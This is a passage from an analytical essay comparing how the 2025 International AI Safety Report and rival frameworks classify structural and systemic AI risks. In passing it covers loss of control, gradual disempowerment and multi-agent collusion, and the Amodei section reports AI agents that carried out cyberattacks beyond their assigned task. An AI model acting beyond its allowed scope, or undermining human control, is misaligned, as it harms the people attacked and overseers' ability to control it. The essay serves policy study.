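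The decline in disclosure has continued. According to Stanford HAI, training code, model size, dataset size and training time are no longer public for several of the systems that use the most resources, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This fits the report's account, but it doesn't confirm that fear of lawsuits was the cause, because companies also have reasons to hide model size and training time from competitors. Of the four, dataset size would be the most relevant to a copyright claim, but a list of sources would be far more useful to a plaintiff. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes legal clarity about copyrighted training data among the conditions that help a country attract private investment in AI infrastructure.

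### The entries compared

The table applies the four questions to each entry as worded in the 2025 report. "Partly" means that the answer is yes for some harms in an entry and no for others, or that the report gives only part of a mechanism.

| Risk | Harm without misuse or malfunction? | Persists if one actor behaves better? | Incentives shown, and direction | Remedy needs collective action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
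| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | Yes: AI to structure | Yes, mostly within countries |
| AI R&D divide | Yes | Yes | Partly: structure to AI, with a loop through talent | Yes |
| Market concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes: a loop in both directions | Yes |
| Single points of failure | No, but dependence makes it worse | Partly: the supplier can fix the flaw, but one customer changes little | Partly: the market is explained, the customers' choice is not | Partly |
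| Environment | Yes | Yes | Partly: the rebound, but not the race for computing power | Yes |
| Privacy | Partly: collection only | Partly | Hardly: one remark on proving identity | Partly |
| Copyright | Yes, unless courts treat training as illegal | Yes | Yes: a loop in both directions | Yes |

The third question, about incentives, separates the entries better than the other three do, because almost any harm that spreads through a whole society requires collective action and persists despite one person's good behaviour. The entries on labour, market concentration and copyright explain why sensible people would make the choices that lead to the harm, and those on market concentration and copyright also describe how the choices strengthen one another. The entry on the environment gives half of such an explanation. Most of the entry on the divide describes an unequal distribution and its costs,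 and most of the entry on privacy describes things that can go wrong.

There is still a good case for including those entries. The report was meant to summarise existing research for governments, and a government needs to know what share of its electricity data centres use, or how far its own researchers depend on foreign chips, whether or not anyone has explained the incentives behind either. Measurement often has to come before explanation. For example, nobody could have tested the rebound effect for AI without an estimate of how much energy AI uses.

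The table has seven rows because the third entry covers two risks with different answers. The report's definition of systemic risks does not require a mechanism, so an entry without one can still qualify. The divide between countries meets the definition easily. Privacy meets it too, if many small leaks and inferences add up to a loss that no test of a single model would reveal.

Leaving out incentives is a problem because the description of a harm influences the choice of remedy. A regulator who relied on the privacy entry would look for leaks and people who exploit them, and would probably find some. But the regulator would have little reason to ask whether companies gain by collecting more personal data each year, an incentive that would remain after every leak was closed.

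## Race pressure, conflict and loss of control in the 2025 report

The 2025 report gives its fullest account of incentives in the chapter on risk management, outside its list of risks. About five pages there cover the "societal challenges" that make every other risk harder to manage, continuing the societal half of the Interim Report's cross-cutting factors. The report discusses the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace under malicious use, and the gradual handover of decisions to machines under malfunctions. It has no entry on war between states.

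### Why a developer would cut corners

The argument starts with the same costs that drive market concentration. The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4 and a few cents for a single query, so a developer with many users can spread the training cost and undercut a smaller one.

Such a market can become "winner takes all", meaning one company captures a very large share even if customers only slightly prefer its product. The report compares this to social media, where new users joined the platforms their friends already used. A developer in such a market has a strong incentive to skip some safety tests if doing so could put it ahead. The report calls the possible result a race to the bottom, as the British government did in 2023.

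The shape of the market can affect whether a developer tests for safety, as an invented example shows. Two developers compete for profits of $1 billion. If they split the market evenly and a month of extra testing costs one of them a tenth of its share, it loses $50 million. If the winner takes everything and the month cuts that developer's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, it loses $300 million in expected profit. In the winner-takes-all market, skipping the month would be more profitable even if the developer expected to pay $200 million for the resulting accidents. Unlike the ten developers in the earlier example, who skipped their tests because most of the benefit went to others, this developer would skip them even if it had to pay for every accident itself.

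The comparison with social media is only partly convincing. People benefit directly when their friends join the same social network, but not when their friends use the same chatbot. More users give an AI developer data and money for its next model, but a rival with enough money can still catch up. If customers can easily switch, spending a few months in second place harms a developer less than the theory suggests, and the pressure to hurry is weaker. The writers list network effects among the conditions present in the AI market but do not measure their strength.

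The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives other reasons for spending too little on safety. Many harms from AI are externalities, like those from pollution or tobacco. Harms may also arrive long after the decision that caused them, and nobody can say how likely they are, so a company compares a certain cost today with an uncertain benefit later.

### Too little competition and too much

The International AI Safety Report also considers a company that already dominates the market. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on one company's products, a government may feel obliged to rescue it by forgiving its debts or giving it money. A company that expects a rescue may take greater risks. Small firms add to the dependence when they give a large company access to their innovations in return for its computing power and latest models. The report says the evidence on whether protected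 companies behave more recklessly is mixed. It uses "systemic risks" here in a sense familiar from banking, for the damage that one company's collapse could do to the economy or national security.

Another of their examples is early commercial aviation, where airlines with high fixed costs and thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety to keep tickets cheap. These airlines underinvested in safety because competition was fierce, whereas the protected AI company does so because it faces almost none. Each mechanism is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to test, because it predicts underinvestment in almost any kind of market. A researcher would have to find out which mechanism applied to a particular company at a particular time.

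The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that nobody has directly studied investment in safety in the AI market. It relies on economic theory and on research into other industries, which it says give cause for concern. That is a fair summary of the evidence, but the size of the effect is unknown, and a race might cut a developer's testing by a few days or by most of its planned schedule.

The International AI Safety Report also notes that a company that releases a dangerous model could lose its customers' trust, so in the long run it may have more reason to invest in safety than the short-term pressure suggests. But this only works if customers can tell which company caused the harm. The report explains a page later that this is difficult because even developers struggle to interpret a model's decisions, and companies keep their training data and procedures secret. Reputation is therefore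 likely to work better against failures that everyone can see, such as a chatbot that threatens its users, than against slow or widely spread harms.

Most of this fits the structural perspective closely. The International AI Safety Report says that a developer may find it hard to commit to strict safety standards alone because doing so could put it at a disadvantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same point about the single agent in their 2019 article. The report describes the incentives explicitly, and the influence runs from structure to AI. It offers no collective remedy because it does not recommend policies. It does mention that special hardware might one day help governments verify agreements across borders, but adds that no reliable version exists yet. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also said that such agreements would need technical means of checking compliance.

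### Attack and defence in cyberspace

The 2019 article warned that AI might help attackers more than defenders and so push states to break into each other's networks early. The 2025 report discusses this balance in its entry on cyber offence. It says AI would favour attackers only if it automated the work of attacking without automating the matching defence, or if attackers had access to the best AI while some defenders lacked it.

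These conditions could hold. Hospitals often have small security budgets and old, complicated networks, and rules and caution slow the adoption of new tools at electricity substations. Attackers don't face these constraints. Much of the software in use was also written before AI tools could find its flaws, and repairing it takes time. After programmers published a fix for the Heartbleed security flaw, many systems remained exposed for weeks because administrators were slow to install it.

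AI can also help defenders. Google used an AI system called Big Sleep to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used software package, and the discovery led to a repair instead of an attack. AI can also help designers find weaknesses in computer chips before they are manufactured. The International AI Safety Report concludes that the overall effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is unclear.

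This is a careful comparison of tools, but it does not cover what a government does when it *believes* that attackers have the advantage, the question that made the subject structural in 2019. The entry describes state-sponsored hackers using AI to translate technical papers, write scripts and avoid detection. It does not discuss whether their governments break into foreign networks partly because they fear that their rivals are doing the same. It comes closest in a remark that restricting research on offensive hacking could weaken a country's security, especially if other countries do not restrict theirs. One state's restraint would then achieve little and might leave it worse off.

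The "malicious use" heading makes this kind of reasoning less likely because it directs attention to people who mean harm and ways to stop them. But in the cybersecurity dilemma, both governments may sincerely think they are defending themselves.

### Passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes, much as the British government's discussion paper did, between *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems. Those systems may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or people may stop checking them because they trust them. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, provide some of the evidence for the passive kind.

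Competition adds to the pressure to delegate decisions to AI, as in Robert Work's forecast about weapons that act at machine speed. Passive loss of control fits as poorly under the heading of malfunctions as it did in the Interim Report. It is a structural risk by the four questions, because one company that kept humans in charge would not stop its rivals from replacing theirs with AI.

The 2025 report gives passive loss of control one paragraph and spends the rest of a ten-page entry on active loss of control, because researchers discuss the active kind more often. It judges how likely loss of control is by two factors, whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. These factors apply only to the active kind, since people can hand over decisions to a system that has no ability to resist them.

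The executive summary describes a broad consensus that current AI lacks the capabilities to cause loss of control, without saying which kind. The main text limits that consensus to *active* loss of control. A minister who read only the summary could reasonably believe that experts had also ruled out the passive kind for now, although the entry contains no such judgement.

### War and nuclear deterrence

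Neither the report's table of contents nor its executive summary mentions war between states or nuclear deterrence, the 2019 article's fullest example. The cyber entry mentions nuclear facilities only because the Stuxnet malware disrupted Iran's.

The introduction offers a partial explanation. It notes that armed forces use narrow AI, for instance in lethal autonomous weapons, but leaves such topics out of the report's scope because other forums cover them. This explains the absence of autonomous weapons. It is less clear why the report also omits military uses of general-purpose AI, since a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan of attack meets its definition of general-purpose AI. The subject may have been awkward because the advisory panel included members nominated by the United States and China, but that is a guess.

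The International AI Safety Report defines a race to the bottom as something that companies or nation states can take part in, and its executive summary says that governments may invest less in managing risk if they think that investment would put them behind other countries. But the detailed explanation, with its fixed costs and market shares, applies only to companies. A defence ministry hurries because it fears what another state could do first, not because its cost per query is too high, and the report does not analyse that fear.

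### Does the placing matter?

The Interim Report's use of cross-cutting factors can be defended on the grounds that competition affects every kind of risk, and the same defence applies to the 2025 report. Its entry on loss of control refers readers to the pages on competition and says that an intense race may make developers less likely to do enough safety work. If the report had listed competition as a seventh systemic risk, readers might have thought of it as separate from accidents and cyberattacks.

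But the report does not scrutinize competition the way it does the risks on its list. Unlike most entries on that list, the pages on competition have no passage on new findings and only a few scattered remarks on missing evidence.

In its chapter on assessment, the International AI Safety Report defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It describes four ways to assess the risks of general-purpose AI: standard tests of the model, red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave), tests in realistic conditions, and long-term studies of a system's effects on society. All four examine AI systems and their effects on people, so none would reveal that a company had cut its testing from eight weeks to three because a rival was about to launch. The report also says that evaluators can start from published lists of hazards, so a danger missing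 from these lists may well be missing from the evaluations too.

Thin evidence can't explain the difference, because loss of control has its own entry even though the report calls its scenarios hypothetical and says experts disagree widely about their likelihood. The report could have treated a race between developers the same way, with competing estimates and a list of needed studies. Instead, the analysis of why companies race moved to another chapter almost intact, but without the demand for an estimate of how likely a harmful race is and how much damage it would do.

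### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies publicly described how their safety decisions depended on their rivals. The clearest case is Anthropic, which had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect from February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

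This is the mechanism from the 2025 report, written into a company rule. It is better evidence than the Uber case because Anthropic stated the condition in advance. It doesn't show that Anthropic ever released a less safe model because of the rule, or that it would have kept the old promise without rivals. A company also has reason to blame its competitors for a decision that suits it anyway.

In July, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His two main reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that AI agents in an OpenAI experiment had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He described the race to the bottom as making such risks more acute, and the 2025 report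 treats it the same way.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A race can therefore continue even when all the developers want to stop, if the law prevents them from making an agreement to do so.

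*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. One would expect this if each company preferred a slower race but feared slowing down alone, but also if each wanted good publicity, since agreeing in public is easy.

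Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the point about the race but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A speed limit that applied to everyone would probably hurt the leader least, because it would slow the companies trying to catch up.

There are small signs that restraint puts AI companies at a disadvantage. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the pledges unsettled some of the companies' startup customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that such a slowdown was likely.

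On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. It said it wanted better security and alignment first. No rival had to make the same commitment. A simple version of the theory would not predict this delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving the model's capabilities to safety and security, although smaller research projects continued.

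The delay is consistent with the theory if Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. A company that is months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead, and February's policy had kept the option of pausing for that situation. A better test would be whether Anthropic also waits when it is behind.

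In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the race to the bottom "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practices. This resembles the 2025 report's argument about reputation, with employees in place of customers. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and applicants who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

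He also admits that the method works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic encourages others to race in capabilities as well as in safety, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which might suggest that investors saw little harm in the delay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

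Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one, but it wanted Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between what a company will do alone and what it would accept if everyone had to do it is a rough indication of how much competition affects its choices. It is rough because Anthropic may have asked for more than it expected to get, and because the law was partly meant for more capable models than those of 2026. Amodei concluded that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

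An American law would not bind China. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, although Kilian had described those restrictions as one step in a loop of growing distrust. The 2025 report's pages on competition offer little help with this problem because they use economics to explain how companies behave rather than states.

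The evaluators inside the companies could eventually supply the direct evidence on safety investment that the 2025 report lacked. With an employee's access, they could see how long a company had planned to test a model and whether it shortened the tests after a rival announced a release. Under Amodei's September plan, evaluators would report incidents, help assess the models and check that companies keep their safety commitments, but the plan does not include recording how competition affects testing schedules.

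## Criticism and rival classifications in 2025

Within months of the 2025 report's publication, other writers had classified the same risks differently. Some objected to how the report's list was chosen. Others proposed schemes that defined "structural" or "systemic" differently. In July, the EU's new rulebook for AI developers listed four systemic risks, none of which was among the report's six.

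### A list without an explanation

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded within a week. He works on system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) points out that the report neither discusses how complete its lists of risks are nor explains how the entries were chosen and negotiated. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing risk was considered and rejected, left to another body or overlooked. Dobbe's introduction suggests one possible omission, the threat to democracy from the people who own AI and other critical technology. The report has entries on market concentration and the manipulation of public opinion, but none on political power of this kind.

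The report's mandate is only a partial answer to this complaint. Governments had asked for a review of existing research, so a risk with little research behind it was unlikely to get an entry, and the scope rules excluded narrow AI. Within these limits, the report could still have briefly explained how the writers chose its six entries. That would have helped readers interpret omissions such as the race between developers, which the report analyses at length but does not list as a risk.

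Dobbe also complains that the report deals mainly with technical remedies. In system safety, an AI model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, because safety depends on how the model, its users, their organisation and its rules work together. He distinguishes safety from reliability. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute people. Weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but the errors seldom cause accidents because pilots train for sudden changes and receive new measurements during the flight.

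Dobbe objects to the report's definition of a "system", which includes the model, its interface and its filters but not the people who use it. Because this definition leaves people out, harms that arise between people and a working product need another category, and many end up under systemic risks. On Dobbe's wider definition, a hospital whose staff trusted a good model too much would have a faulty system, and the line between malfunctions and systemic risks would move.

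The ban on policy recommendations probably pushed the writers towards technical remedies. They could report how many attacks a filter had blocked without advising anyone, while a passage on licensing rules would soon read like advice. But the mandate allowed them to review research on staff training or accident investigation. They also begin their chapter on risk management with a definition of system safety that includes organisational structures and human factors. Dobbe finds this encouraging and thinks the definition belonged in the executive summary.

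System safety overlaps with the structural perspective but does not replace it. Dobbe notes that competitive or financial pressure, a structural influence on AI, often leads companies to patch software they should redesign. But his method works best when somebody is responsible for the whole system and can change it, as a hospital or an airline can. Each of the ten developers in the earlier example could use it to reduce its own 5% risk, but the method would not give any of them a reason to pay for the work. Dobbe also advises users in safety-critical fields that they may do better with simpler models, which is more useful to them because a hospital can follow this advice alone.

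### Structural risk as a developer sees it

In April 2025 Google DeepMind's researchers used the word "structural" for one of four areas of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*:

- *Misuse*: a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
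- *Structural risks*: several people, organisations or AI systems interact and cause harm that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

Allan Dafoe, one of the two people who proposed the structural perspective in 2019, is a listed author of the paper but is not marked as a core contributor. His authorship does not show that he wrote this definition. Rohin Shah, the first author, and Sebastian Farquhar had both taken part in the 2023 argument over the words "accident" and "misuse".

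The definition resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 single-agent test, but it applies to a particular harm rather than to the level of risk. An accident at one of the ten developers would not count, because more testing by that developer would have prevented it. The Uber crash would not count either, because an attentive driver would probably have avoided it.

The researchers say that their four areas overlap and may not cover everything, and they group risks by the kind of remedy that would help. Their scheme handles the gradual handover of decisions to machines better than the report's does. The report puts both active and passive loss of control under malfunctions. The researchers place the active kind under misalignment, and the passive kind fits their definition of structural risks.

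The researchers define structural risks but then set them aside. They say that this area is much bigger than the other risk areas, that each structural risk often needs its own approach, and that a developer is poorly placed to help because the remedies often require new norms or institutions. They add that their technical work could still help governments, since a regulator can only require a model to follow a rule if developers know how to train it to do so. They also want wider agreement on safety standards to prevent a race to the bottom.

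This is a sensible division of labour for a technical paper, and it is consistent with the 2019 article's view that safety is partly a political problem. But Google DeepMind is also one of the companies in the race. Without waiting for any new institution, it could, for example, publish how often it has shortened its tests because of a rival's release.

Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the same four labels to AI agents. The institute hosted the 2025 report's secretariat under its earlier name. As examples of structural risks, Stein suggests that many customers' agents might withdraw money at the same moment and start a bank run, or that agents able to make phone calls might flood emergency lines meant for people. Stein describes structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. The 2025 report, by contrast,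 could cite a measured loss of income among freelance writers, partly because its category covers the ordinary effects of adoption as well as the interaction of many agents.

### How people could lose their hold on economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the 2025 report, describes a risk that runs through several of the report's entries. One of its six authors, David Krueger, had argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI is structural. The paper gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think that the need for human work may matter more, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society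 without it. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of both kinds of influence, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

They begin with the economy, where companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. But a company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and avoid the payroll taxes and minimum wages that apply to people. A company that insists on close human supervision will fall behind those that do not. Young people will also see less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which will make employers more dependent on AI.

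Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Even if people stayed rich through shares or government payments, they would have less say in what the economy produced.

The argument about culture is that harmful ideas could spread without needing healthy human followers if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers usually died out with them, because only people could pass it on. The main example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues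 concede that Sydney did little harm. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text, but this falls far short of people losing control of culture.

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Suppose a hypothetical government collects $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from AI companies. A policy that cut workers' incomes by a quarter would cost the government about $20 billion a year. If the shares were reversed, the same policy would cost it only about $5 billion. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, while automated forces might obey it.

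The comparison with oil has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes. But oil does not replace judges, soldiers and tax inspectors, so the comparison tests only part of the argument.

Kulveit and colleagues then consider the reply that the state, the economy and culture can keep one another in check, and give three reasons to doubt it. One of the three can also influence the others harmfully, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. The same pressure to replace people acts on all three at once. And if one institution protects people from another, they come to depend on the protector. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would make citizens dependent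 on the state when it no longer depended on them.

This last point best shows what separate entries can miss. The 2025 report's entry on labour markets discusses support for displaced workers, and a reader might think a guaranteed income would fully address that risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the payments solve one problem but may worsen another, in an institution that has no entry in the report. Someone who read the entries one at a time could just as easily miss the link between large AI companies and the laws that govern them.

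Gradual disempowerment is structural on all four questions. It can happen without misuse or malfunction, one cautious company or country would hardly change the outcome, the incentives are explicit, and the remedies include international agreements. Kulveit and colleagues also describe feedback loops in which AI changes people's incentives and the new incentives lead to more use of AI.

But a chain of causes is harder to check than a list. If each of five links had an 80% chance of holding and the links were independent, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the links strengthen one another, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure, but they do not estimate any of those probabilities. They propose metrics that could help, such as AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and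 the complexity of new laws. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

An entry in the report can be right even if the others are wrong, and researchers can test it now. Evidence on jobs in early 2026 still showed no effect on overall employment. That is compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could begin much later, but it doesn't support the first link in that argument. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

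A classification can also list risks separately and still show how they are connected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one or several agents cause it, and whether the chain of causes is linear. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and is not linear. A flowchart then traces a path from capable AI, through its widespread use, to people who have lost their jobs and cannot afford to live. Most of the remedies come late in this sequence, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs, so a developer could do little by changing the model.

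### Risks between AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, study a narrower subject, the risks that arise when many AI agents deal with one another. Kulveit is also one of the 44 authors of this report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They describe three ways for such a group to fail:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
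- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate when we do not want them to, for instance when sellers' agents keep prices high in a market that depends on competition.

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough, because obedient agents can still come into conflict when their owners' interests differ. They also argue that testing agents in isolation misses errors that are harmless in one agent but dangerous in a network. Their work describes in technical terms the problem in Steven Byrnes's example of two obedient military AIs that together destroy humanity.

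Hammond and colleagues separately list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures, such as private information, selection pressures and difficulty in making credible promises. The 2025 report also separates risks from the factors behind them. Hammond and colleagues define each factor, give examples and suggest directions for research, as they do for each failure. Their work covers only part of the structural idea, since most of the agents in it are machines. A price war between two human-run companies would fall outside it, even if AI had caused the price war.

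### The case for a broad list

Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on the 2025 report, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, made a good case for considering a wide range of social harms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI is likely to develop like electricity or the internet, with large effects that take decades to arrive and people remaining in control.

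Narayanan and Kapoor list "systemic risks", which they define as large-scale harms that go beyond the immediate effects of any particular AI system. The list includes entrenched discrimination, job losses in specific occupations, inequality, concentrated power, a weaker free press, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. Their definition is very close to the one in the 2025 report, but the lists differ. Theirs includes several political harms that have no entry of their own in the report. It also counts entrenched bias as systemic, while the report puts bias under malfunctions. It does not mention copyright or the environment.

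"AI as Normal Technology" argues that systemic risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies society's existing instabilities. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality without any machine escaping control. The argument is a structural explanation in outline, since it starts from what people want and what AI lets them do. It does not explain separately each harm the paper lists, and some, such as the decline of the free press, would need their own explanation.

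They also consider which remedies would make other risks worse. Someone who fears a superintelligent AI may want only a few closely watched companies to build powerful models. That would reduce competition and leave more customers dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them. Someone who fears concentrated power may want developers to publish their models, but a dangerous model would then be harder to contain. A government can use a report that covers both kinds of risk to see what it would give up with either policy.

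Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 2025 report that competing companies race to the bottom on safety when others suffer the harm. They consider this an old and manageable problem, and cite American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and airlines as examples. In their view, the race ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

Their main AI example is self-driving cars, and they use Uber to make a different point from the 2019 article. Uber's self-driving unit had a lax safety culture, and the company later had to sell it. Waymo was careful and led the field, while its rival Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was about to shut down. The sample is only four companies, including Tesla, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example is better evidence that regulation works than that the market rewards safety by itself. They concede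 that social media turned out worse, because harms are much harder to trace to a particular product.

They leave military AI out of their analysis, which limits what they can say about states. A country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the accidents itself, so they see no clear reason for governments to compete by lowering safety standards. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But the most detailed examples in the 2019 article were nuclear deterrence and cyberattacks between states, and this argument does not apply to those.

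Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect harm to build up gradually as people follow ordinary incentives. The two groups disagree about whether people will remain necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI cannot yet do and to spend a growing share of their working time supervising AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the supervisors too. Narayanan and Kapoor also think adoption is slower than headlines suggest. Around 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

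The evidence so far does not settle the matter. Stein tracked the tools that developers publish for AI agents and found that the share of use going to tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Agents are therefore being given tools to do more than read and summarise. But Stein measured use by downloads, which do not show whether anyone ran the tools or checked the results. Software development and other IT work also accounted for 90% of the downloads.

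Narayanan and Kapoor write more about why systemic risks matter than about how to reduce them. Their general remedy is resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks without losing its essential functions. They developed this idea mainly for catastrophic risks, and later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer about its role in addressing more diffuse ones.

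### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU uses the term "systemic risk" for a nearly opposite set of risks. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

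The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns this definition into tasks for developers. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

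| Risk | 2025 report | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Malicious use | Systemic |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Systemic |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use | Systemic |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Systemic |
| Labour markets | Systemic | Not among the four |
| AI R&D divide | Systemic | Not among the four |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic | Not among the four |
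| Environment | Systemic | Not among the four |
| Privacy | Systemic | Not among the four |
| Copyright | Systemic | In a separate chapter on copyright |

The definitions differ because the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the report uses the term for risks that go beyond what individual models can do. They are closest on single points of failure, since a flaw in one widely used model could spread through thousands of products, much as the Act describes.

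Each meaning suits its purpose. The EU wanted to impose duties on the companies that build the models, so the Code focuses on risks that a developer can test for and reduce by itself. The report describes the effects of AI for governments, which have to deal with unemployment and electricity demand regardless of who caused them. The EU's "systemic risks" are therefore largely those for which better conduct by one company helps most, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk for cases in which it helps little.

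Dobbe notes that Bengio, who chaired the report, also chaired the Code's working group on technical measures against systemic risk. Dobbe made the same objection to the draft Code as to the report, because the Code's drafters had split technical and non-technical measures between separate groups.

Two invented cases show how the report and the Act differ on what counts as a systemic risk. In one, a company tests a new translation model for all four of the Code's risks and finds nothing wrong. Publishers across Europe adopt it and thousands of translators lose their work. This would be a systemic risk in the report, but probably not under the Act if an older, cheaper model could have replaced the translators just as well. In the other, thieves steal an advanced model and use it to design a pathogen. This is a systemic risk under the Act even though the developer never released the model, but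 the report classifies it as malicious use.

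## The 2026 report: from six systemic risks to two

The 2025 report included the six systemic risks that first appeared in the Interim Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but under systemic risks they kept only labour markets and added human autonomy.

| Part of the report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
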